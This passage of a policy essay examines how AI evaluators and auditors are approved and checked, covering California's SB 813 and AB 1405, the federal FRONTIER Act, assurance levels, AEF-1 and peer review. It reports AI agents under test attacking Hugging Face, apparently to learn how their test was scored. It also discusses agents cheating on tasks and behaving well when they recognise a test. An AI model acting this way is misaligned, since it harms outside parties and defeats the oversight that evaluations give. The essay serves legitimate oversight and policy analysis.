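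These groups represent companies that auditors would examine, and a company that assesses its own product has a conflict of interest. But they are right that standards are missing, and lawmakers made a concession. An earlier version of the bill would have required auditors to follow widely recognised standards without exception. The final law includes the phrase “to the extent appropriate standards are available”, which allows for the possibility that there are none.

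Supporters replied that the profession needed a starting point. TechEquity Action, an advocacy group, argued that the bill would help auditors document good practice and improve it. Oakland Privacy expected people to train as auditors once there was demand, and thought a public list would help companies find them. The Senate Judiciary Committee also cited NTIA's advice that evaluators without agreed standards should show how they reached their conclusions. The registered procedures would show some of this, although auditors could redact trade secrets and the results would stay with their clients.

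In 2025, when the bill had no exemption for accountants, the California Board of Accountancy warned of inconsistencies in who did the audits and how, and of large differences in cost. The final law deals with the overlap between regulators, but two registered auditors can still examine the same system in different ways and charge very different fees. The board regulates a profession that would compete for this work, and its concerns would be more persuasive if accountants themselves had agreed methods for testing AI.

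The Government Operations Agency estimated that running the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under the 2025 version. If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the whole amount, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accountancy firm could afford this, but a start-up with three employees might not. The law allows lower fees, so the legislature could protect small firms by paying part of the cost.

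The debate over SB 813 focused on the seven-member commission. The California Chamber of Commerce told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that no seven people could know enough about healthcare, finance, transport and every other field where companies use AI. It pointed out that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. The chamber also complained that the bill left unclear whether the commission's standards would be advice or, in effect, regulation.

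The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported the bill, thought a standing commission was better than writing technical rules into a statute, because the rules could be out of date before they took effect. This is a good argument for a body that can revise its rules, but it doesn't address the objection about expertise. The working groups in the final law partly address it, because separate groups can study separate fields. Lawmakers also avoided the objection, less satisfyingly, by no longer requiring anybody to write the standards.

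The chamber's alternative risks delay, as the EU's late standards show. A small commission might have written cruder standards but finished them sooner.

TechNet, a network of technology companies, argued that a California standard would add to a patchwork of state rules, and mentioned an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. After Newsom signed the laws, BSA made a similar complaint to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, and urged California to build on national and international work. The final SB 813 requires the agency to do so as far as it can. Differences between state rules also cause less trouble when the rules are voluntary, but this will be less true if other laws start to require an IVO's assessment.

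### Whether IVOs would compete on rigour or leniency

A developer that can choose between IVOs might want the most respected one, or the one most likely to approve its product. Which it prefers depends largely on what it gets from the assessment.

Under the 2025 version of SB 813, every certificate would have given the same legal protection. Suppose a developer expected this protection to save it $50 million in lawsuits, and a strict certifier had a 70 percent chance of approving its model while a lenient one had a 95 percent chance. The lenient certifier would be worth (0.95 − 0.70) × $50 million, or $12.5 million, more to the developer. The strict certifier could hardly make up this difference by lowering its fee. The Attorney General could have tried to remove certifiers that were too lenient, but would have needed some way to recognise them.

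The final law weakens this incentive because the audit isn't conclusive in court. In the factory case, the injured worker's lawyer could show the jury that the audit had never tested a broken sensor. A thorough audit would be harder to attack, so a developer that expects lawsuits has some reason to choose a stricter IVO. Customers and insurers could also encourage developers to choose stricter IVOs if they learned which ones did careful work.

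But a strict IVO may also find faults, and the worker's lawyer might use its report to show that the developer knew about them. A developer can avoid this risk by hiring a lenient IVO or none at all. The law bans fees that depend on the result, but an IVO that hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to please the developer.

Competition is more likely to reward rigour if customers can compare results. They could look at the share of systems in which each IVO found a serious problem, or at how many IVOs had missed a fault that later caused harm. An IVO with unusually safe clients would look lenient on the first measure. SB 813 doesn't require either measure. Paying IVOs from a common pool would probably also help, as it did with environmental auditors.

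### Federal licences for IVOs

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, license IVOs and set their qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice. Large frontier developers would have had to hire a licensed IVO to check their compliance with the law and judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

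The draft left the assessments themselves to private firms. Trahan's office argued in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator and can use the same technologies as AI developers. The draft would also have raised CAISI's budget from $15 million to $100 million a year. CAISI might need much of this money for supervision, because officials have to understand a new method to judge whether it works.

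According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the draft would have let CAISI revoke a licence if the IVO's methods became obsolete. It would also have protected IVOs from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. Without this protection, one disaster could bankrupt every firm that had assessed the model, and few firms might apply for a licence. But immunity would also give an IVO less to lose from a careless assessment, so CAISI's supervision would matter more.

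Industry complained about the auditing rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. After seven weeks of feedback, Obernolte and Trahan narrowed this part and introduced a new version of the frontier AI rules in July, according to Capitol Releases. The new bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), makes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security responsible for licensing.

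| | SB 813 | AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of approval | Designation | Compulsory registration | Licence |
| Who chooses the measures | The applicant proposes them | The auditor, following recognised standards where they exist | The applicant proposes them |
| Does an official judge the measures before work starts? | Possibly | No | Yes |
| Must developers hire an approved evaluator? | No | Not under this law | Yes, if they are very large |

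Like SB 813, the FRONTIER Act requires applicants to propose their own benchmarks and methods. Applicants must also explain how they will keep these up to date. The Under Secretary, with advice from expert panels, may grant a licence only after finding that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure “acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation”. This is the most demanding test of evaluators in any of these laws and bills, and the hardest to apply.

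The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $200 billion and could cause a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected loss equals the expected benefits when the probability of the catastrophe is 2 percent ($200 billion / $10 trillion). An IVO that estimated the probability at 0.5 percent would accept the safeguards, while one that estimated it at 5 percent would reject them.

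There is no established way to measure such a probability, so the Under Secretary would have trouble deciding which IVO had the better method. The definition also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. If the benefits were $1 trillion, the safeguards would be acceptable at any probability below 10 percent.

The bill gives IVOs a stronger reason to be strict than California does. An IVO loses its licence if a model it verified turns out not to have acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This should discourage an IVO from approving a model it has doubts about. But a model with a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe would cause none 95 percent of the time. In those cases, the Under Secretary would have to find the IVO's mistake by re-examining the safeguards, and would need a reliable method for doing so.

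Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the past three years would have to hire an IVO. This requirement would start no earlier than a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO with the capacity to take on a client. If no applicant had an adequate plan, no developer would need an IVO. This avoids the situation in Article 43(1) of the EU's AI Act, where companies may need an assessor that doesn't exist, but slow licensing would postpone the assessments.

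Large developers would need a separate yearly audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks, under rules that closely resemble those in Illinois. These auditors wouldn't need a licence. Congress would require one only for judging whether the safeguards are good enough, which is harder than checking records against promises. This makes sense because a bad judgement about safeguards could do more harm, but there is also the least agreement on how to make that judgement.

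At least every six months, the IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to soften the conclusions before officials saw them. The IVO would also have to describe any limits on its access.

The *FRONTIER Act* was still in committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan. Policy Gradients reports that the bill would override some new state laws on third-party auditing, but other states are not waiting for Congress. A policy analyst told MLex that 2027 would be “the year of the AI audit”. OpenAI and Anthropic supported both Californian laws but would prefer a federal standard.

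The White House has so far relied on a voluntary accord, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. It covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord isn't legally enforceable, so a signatory that hired a weak auditor would mainly risk its reputation.

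### Anthropic's move towards compulsory evaluation

Anthropic has changed its position on how soon governments should make outside evaluation compulsory. In 2024 it expected the law to eventually require some form of third-party testing, but thought it wasn't obvious which standards would be appropriate. It wanted industry, government and academics to build a prototype and gather evidence first.

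By June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for binding rules modelled on aviation safety, arguing that risks which had once seemed abstract were now “clearly here”. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes his proposal that qualified third parties test powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other risks worse. Under it, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

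That is a reason to act sooner, but it doesn't settle which standards to use, a question Anthropic itself raised in 2024. If two evaluators disagreed, an AI regulator would have no agreed tests to consult, whereas an aviation regulator can draw on agreed tests of wings and engines and decades of crash investigations.

The more detailed framework Anthropic published with the essay partly avoids this difficulty. An evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report, get access to the developer's most capable models and publish a review. In the review, the evaluator would assess the report's reasoning and state whether it disagreed with any of the main claims. Two evaluators could do this well and reach different conclusions, as long as they explained their reasons.

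Anthropic also wants governments to publish standards for evaluators and explore a licensing system, a weaker commitment than its call for compulsory evaluation. Governments could fund evaluators directly or arrange a common pool of funding, so that no evaluator depends on one developer. These rules would apply to Anthropic too, but it can afford to comply more easily than a smaller rival.

Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish what they liked, including complaints about how the developer had treated them. METR did not have this freedom when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

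## Assurance levels, evaluators' own rules and peer review

Under the Californian laws and the bill in Congress, an evaluator is approved, and customers then have to trust its work. Some researchers and evaluators would rather have the work itself judged. Under their proposals, auditors would state how deeply they had examined a company, evaluators would follow common rules on access and independence, and other evaluators would check the results. Most of this could start before any government decides who is competent.

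### Four levels of confidence in an audit

The January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes grades for audits as well as tiers of certification for auditors. According to the news summary *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, Miles Brundage wrote the paper with colleagues at 27 other institutions. Brundage is one of the former OpenAI staff behind the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which aims to set standards for audits of AI models. AVERI has no official powers, so its grades will matter only if auditors, customers or lawmakers adopt them.

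The paper calls the grades AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | The auditor found no glaring problem in one system, but relied heavily on the company's own statements |
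| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Parts of the model's inner workings, samples of training and test records, the company's full safety arguments, staff interviews | The company did what it claimed in the areas the auditor sampled, unless it set out to deceive her |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full, continuous monitoring, any process or decision | The conclusion is very likely true, although sophisticated deception could still escape the auditor |
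| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The conclusion holds even if the company tries hard to cheat |

Suppose a developer claims to have trained only three large models this year. At AAL-1, the auditor asks for a written statement and mostly has to believe it. At AAL-2, she compares the claim with samples of the company's computing records, which could expose a careless mistake but probably not deliberate concealment. At AAL-3, she follows the company's computing use all year, so a fourth large model would be hard to hide. At AAL-4, she also checks the hardware and its logs in case the company has tampered with them.

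Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of an AAL-1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 at $1 million or more, and the higher levels at several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They considered AAL-4 infeasible when they wrote, but thought it might be ready by late 2027 if investment started soon. Governments might want AAL-4 to verify, for example, a US-China agreement on AI safety, where neither country would trust the other's claims.

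Even the best assessments in late 2025 reached only AAL-1, the lowest level on this scale. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. They usually tested a model once, under a confidential contract, and the company could then update the system without having them test it again. Few examined how the company made safety decisions, and some developers didn't name the evaluators they had used.

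Brundage and colleagues are particularly concerned about audits that are right about one part of a company but misleading about the rest. An auditor might correctly find that a chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks, while the developer's staff use a more capable model with no such safeguards. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal models, its computing hardware and the people who decide on releases.

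A customer, or a regulator with access to the contract, can fairly easily check whether an auditor has earned a given assurance level by asking how many months the work took, which records the auditor saw and whether she interviewed staff. These questions have factual answers, unlike the question of whether she is good at testing AI agents.

But the levels mainly describe how much an auditor saw, and an auditor who saw a lot may still have measured the wrong thing. Two auditors could spend six months inside OpenAI with AAL-2 access and still report very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how they counted the model's cheating. Brundage and colleagues accept that there are no agreed criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier AI. They want the criteria fixed before an audit starts, drawing on laws, standards and the company's own promises, with experts filling the gaps.

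The labels could also confuse buyers. An AAL-3 auditor might conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible, but someone who saw only "AAL-3 audited" in an advertisement would probably think the company had done well.

### Building up standards and accreditation in stages

Brundage and colleagues worry that rigid standards could encourage box-ticking and that loose ones could let companies look for an auditor who will give them a favorable opinion. They propose keeping the goals of an audit stable while letting its methods change as AI changes.

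They want the first pressure on auditors to come from outside government. AI companies, donors, investors and insurers would pay for regular public reports on the number and quality of audits. One proposed measure is whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Customers and insurers could then favour companies with better audits.

An accreditation programme would raise its requirements over time. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit, and the programme would train academics who already have many of the necessary skills. These measures are sensible because evaluators need practice before they can earn a credential, though newcomers would still depend on an established auditor to hire them.

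Finally, a non-profit supervisor would set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. Governments would approve its standards, and its board would have significant representation from outside the AI and auditing industries. By then the supervisor should have a record of real audits to learn from, which a licensing office opened now would lack. The plan is weakest before the supervisor exists, because a company that dislikes a critical audit can hire a different auditor next time.

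### Rules that evaluators write for themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, has written a standard called AEF-1. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes it as the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. AEF-1 deals mostly with the terms on which evaluators work.

Evaluators following AEF-1 disclose who they are, what they examined, and any limits on their access or on what they can publish. They also disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and don't accept fees that depend on the result. They must be free to choose their methods, including what to measure, how to draw out the behaviour they are looking for, and what counts as failure.

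Suppose a developer hires an evaluator to find out whether a chatbot will help a stalker track someone down, and gives her 200 prompts written by its own staff. If she can run only those prompts, she is just rechecking the developer's own test. If she can choose her own methods, she can also pose as a worried brother or spread the request over several conversations.

The same freedom allows two evaluators to use incompatible tests, so AEF-1 makes their results easier to interpret but not necessarily easier to compare. Disclosing a limit on an evaluator's independence also doesn't remove it. METR disclosed that OpenAI could block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI still had that power.

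A common set of terms should help small evaluators most. A firm with three employees has little chance of persuading a large developer's lawyers to drop a clause. If every good evaluator refused the same clause, the developer would have to give way or go without an evaluation. But AEF-1 is voluntary, so a developer can look for an evaluator that accepts worse terms. Brundage and colleagues want independent watchdogs to report publicly which assessments meet AEF-1, which would at least make such choices visible.

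AEF-1's rules on fees and disclosure could stay useful for years, but tests of AI agents go out of date much faster. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), David Manheim and colleagues proposed addressing this problem with a permanent board that would keep developing and revising auditing methods. They argued that writing more auditing standards could do harm, because inconsistent standards would multiply and auditors would ignore them as the technology changed.

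After OpenAI withdrew its recommendation for SWE-bench Pro, evaluators who missed the announcement may have gone on using the faulty benchmark. A board might have helped by telling all of them to stop or by publishing a corrected version.

Frequent revision would make results harder to compare over time. If a board decided in March that evaluators should count cheating as failure, a model's score could fall between February and April even though the model hadn't changed. The board could number its editions and have evaluators retest a few older models under each new one. It would also need members who understand the tests, and many of them would come from the evaluators and developers affected by its decisions.

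### How one evaluator could check another

Peer review can begin with less agreement than a standard requires, because a reviewer can often spot a mistake without knowing the right answer. For example, she can notice that the scoring software ignored half the transcripts without knowing the agent's true time horizon.

Suppose an evaluator wants to measure how often an AI agent cheats when it does a company's bookkeeping. Before starting, he writes down what he will count as cheating and how he will treat doubtful cases. He then runs the test and publishes the prompts, the settings, the scoring code and as many of the transcripts as he safely can. A second evaluator reviews the work, and both publish their conclusions, including any disagreement they couldn't resolve.

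The second evaluator can repeat the evaluation, review its method or review the assessment as a whole, a distinction made by the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group of large AI developers. Repeating the test with the same materials should reveal a mistake in running it, like the one in Singapore's first GSM8K score. But if every invented invoice in the test is in dollars, a repeat will miss a fault that appears only with other currencies. A reviewer who reads the method might notice that other currencies are missing, and one who writes a new set of invoices would have a good chance of finding the fault.

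Reviewers also need to know what the first evaluator was trying to find out. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to explain their purpose and the type of user they have in mind. If the bookkeeping test simulates use by an ordinary office worker, a reviewer who shows that a skilled hacker can make the agent steal money hasn't refuted it, because the reviewer has answered a different question.

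Some material is too dangerous to publish. UK AISI, summarising the Canadian advice, mentions data on weapons and cyberattacks, and methods for getting around a model's safeguards. Evaluators may also keep test questions secret so that developers can't train their models on the answers. Peer reviewers can examine this material under a confidentiality agreement, which gives peer review an advantage over relying on the public to find mistakes.

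Two evaluators can agree on most transcripts and still often disagree about which ones show cheating. Suppose both read the same 200 transcripts of the bookkeeping agent, and each marks 20 as cheating. They both mark 12 of the same transcripts, and each also marks 8 that the other considers honest. Both consider the remaining 172 honest, so they agree on 184 out of 200, or 92 percent. But two people who each marked 20 transcripts at random would be expected to agree on 82 percent, because most transcripts would go unmarked. Of the 28 transcripts that at least one evaluator marked, they agree on 43 percent.

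The 16 disputed transcripts are the most useful result of this exercise. Perhaps the agent rounded some figures to make the accounts balance, and only one evaluator counted that as cheating. Once the evaluators publish the cases, others can debate whether such rounding is cheating and perhaps agree on a rule. A licensing exam could use that rule only after evaluators had worked it out.

Peer review, together with training, helped the food inspectors in the trial that Raji and colleagues cite. But the inspectors could correct each other by pointing to a shared health code. AI evaluators have no agreed standard, so they would sometimes have to finish a review without knowing who was right.

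In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's models for safety problems. Rival developers have the necessary skills and computers, and a commercial reason to find faults. But each also has a reason to be lenient, because the other will be testing its models too.

### One investigation by METR and Redwood Research

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI and two independent research firms had published reports on the attack. A reader could easily take this to mean that two outside organisations had examined the attack separately and confirmed each other's findings.

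METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, jointly carried out one investigation and published one report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood under contract to METR. The investigators could correct each other's mistakes, but neither organisation produced separate findings to compare with the other's.

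The investigators had unusually good access. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back after their first draft raised questions about the data, and again after their second noted that the data was incomplete. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

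The extra visits improved the work. The investigators had thought a word in the agents' messages was the name of a project phase, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent. A team with only one two-day visit might have published the mistake.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to a period it chose, and excluded its own inquiry, its plans for preventing another attack, and a later breach of its own systems. The published report can help readers understand how the agents behaved, but it isn't an independent judgement on whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

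OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private version had more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the rest. METR stated that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledged that it relies on good relationships with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in. This influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

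METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The investigators needed the models because there were too many long transcripts for a small team to read in the time available. They had AI agents do much of the reading, and warned that the agents were often unreliable. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a short news notice, adds that METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

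Free computing power is probably less corrupting than a fee, since METR couldn't pay salaries with it. But it made the investigation depend on OpenAI's generosity, and repeating the work without free credits would be expensive. The credits alone were worth as much as Brundage and colleagues expected a whole AAL-1 audit to cost. A university group that doubted the findings could hardly repeat the investigation unless OpenAI gave it the same data and similar credits.

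Using a related model is a different kind of risk, because two evaluators who use the same model to read transcripts may agree with each other and both be wrong. Suppose an AI reader overlooks 20 percent of the important messages. If a second reader also overlooks 20 percent but has unrelated weaknesses, both will miss only about 4 percent (0.20 × 0.20). If its weaknesses are exactly the same, both will miss the full 20 percent.

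OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the company's own account. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. METR didn't see the report before publication and wasn't asked to confirm it. The report drew partly on METR and Redwood's work, so a point that appears in both accounts shouldn't be treated as independently confirmed.

METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. This is an interpretation of a very large record, and it matters for how OpenAI should train its next models. In a peer review, a second team could read the same transcripts and judge why the agents attacked, without seeing METR's conclusion. If the second team thought the agents were trying to steal the test's answers, the two teams could publish the passages on which they disagreed.

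OpenAI also reported that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype it never intended to release. An evaluator who tested only OpenAI's public products would not have examined it, which supports the argument for auditing whole companies.

METR has since called for companies to track incidents of this sort and thoroughly investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Independent researchers would lead or review the investigations, and would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

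### Why American accountants lost the job of reviewing each other

American accountancy firms relied on peer review for about 25 years. Every three years, a firm that audited public companies had another firm examine its quality controls and a sample of its audits. Deloitte, one of Arthur Andersen's main competitors, reviewed Andersen and gave a favourable opinion shortly before Andersen collapsed in 2002. Andersen had audited Enron, an energy company that hid large debts from its investors.

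Deloitte's review was not necessarily careless, because it judged Andersen's general system of quality control, and a firm with good procedures on paper can still do a terrible audit for one important client. But investors could reasonably expect a review of an auditor to detect, or at least deter, serious failures. The big firms also had reasons to be lenient with each other, since they all faced similar reviews and a scandal at one would damage trust in the rest.

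Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and can fine firms or bar them from auditing public companies. Peer review still covers accountants' work for private companies.

Brundage and colleagues note that even with public inspection, financial auditors still struggle with conflicts of interest and with a focus on procedure that can miss larger problems. They nevertheless model their proposed supervisor of AI auditors on the PCAOB, because it has powers that competing firms lack when they review each other.

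PCAOB-style inspection would be harder in AI, because PCAOB inspectors can compare an audit file with written auditing standards, while inspectors of AI evaluations would often have no such standards. Deloitte had detailed professional rules to work from when it reviewed Andersen, and its review still failed to prevent a disaster. AI evaluators reviewing each other would have similar reasons to be lenient and fewer rules to apply.

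As one inspection method, Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. This would be peer review under public control, because the supervisor would choose the second auditor and decide what to do with the result. The second auditor would supply the technical judgement that the supervisor's own staff might lack.

### Too few reviewers, with too much in common

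Few people can evaluate the most capable AI models, and many of them know each other. A researcher who reviews METR's work this year may want to work there next year, or need METR to review hers. She may also have learned the subject from the same papers as METR's staff and use the same software, so she could miss the same faults even if she is impartial.

An evaluator and its reviewer may also share a funder. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, philanthropic donations have helped pay for independent assessments, but this funding is unpredictable and too small. If one foundation pays both the evaluator and the reviewer, it can influence them without interfering, because both may concentrate on the risks it cares about and not ask whether those are the right ones.

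The article proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. But the Forum is the developers' organisation, so the fund would need independent people to choose the evaluators and reviewers. Otherwise the companies could collectively favour lenient ones.

Reviewers from other fields could help with part of the work. A statistician who has never tested a chatbot can see that ten questions are too few. A biologist can say whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work in a laboratory. Neither is likely to notice that an agent behaved well only because it recognised the test. Another AI evaluator may be the only suitable reviewer for that, and a government inspector would probably have to ask one for advice.

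That is a good reason to use peer reviewers, but not to let evaluators choose them. A public body could keep a list of possible reviewers and draw one at random, excluding anyone with recent ties to the evaluator or developer. It could pay the reviewer itself and publish the review even if the evaluator objected. If the list were very short, the body might have to allow some ties and disclose them.

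The reviewer would also need the same access as the first evaluator, which the developer can currently refuse. A developer would have little reason to pay for a second opinion if it liked the first result, and if it didn't, it might agree only to a reviewer it expected to be more lenient. A law or contract could require the developer to commit, before the first results are known, to giving the reviewer access.

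Reviewing every evaluation in full would roughly double the cost. The public body could instead pick one in ten completed evaluations and have someone else repeat them. If each repeat cost as much as the original, this would add about 10 percent to the total. Evaluators would not know in advance which evaluations would be repeated, so they would have a reason to do all of them carefully.
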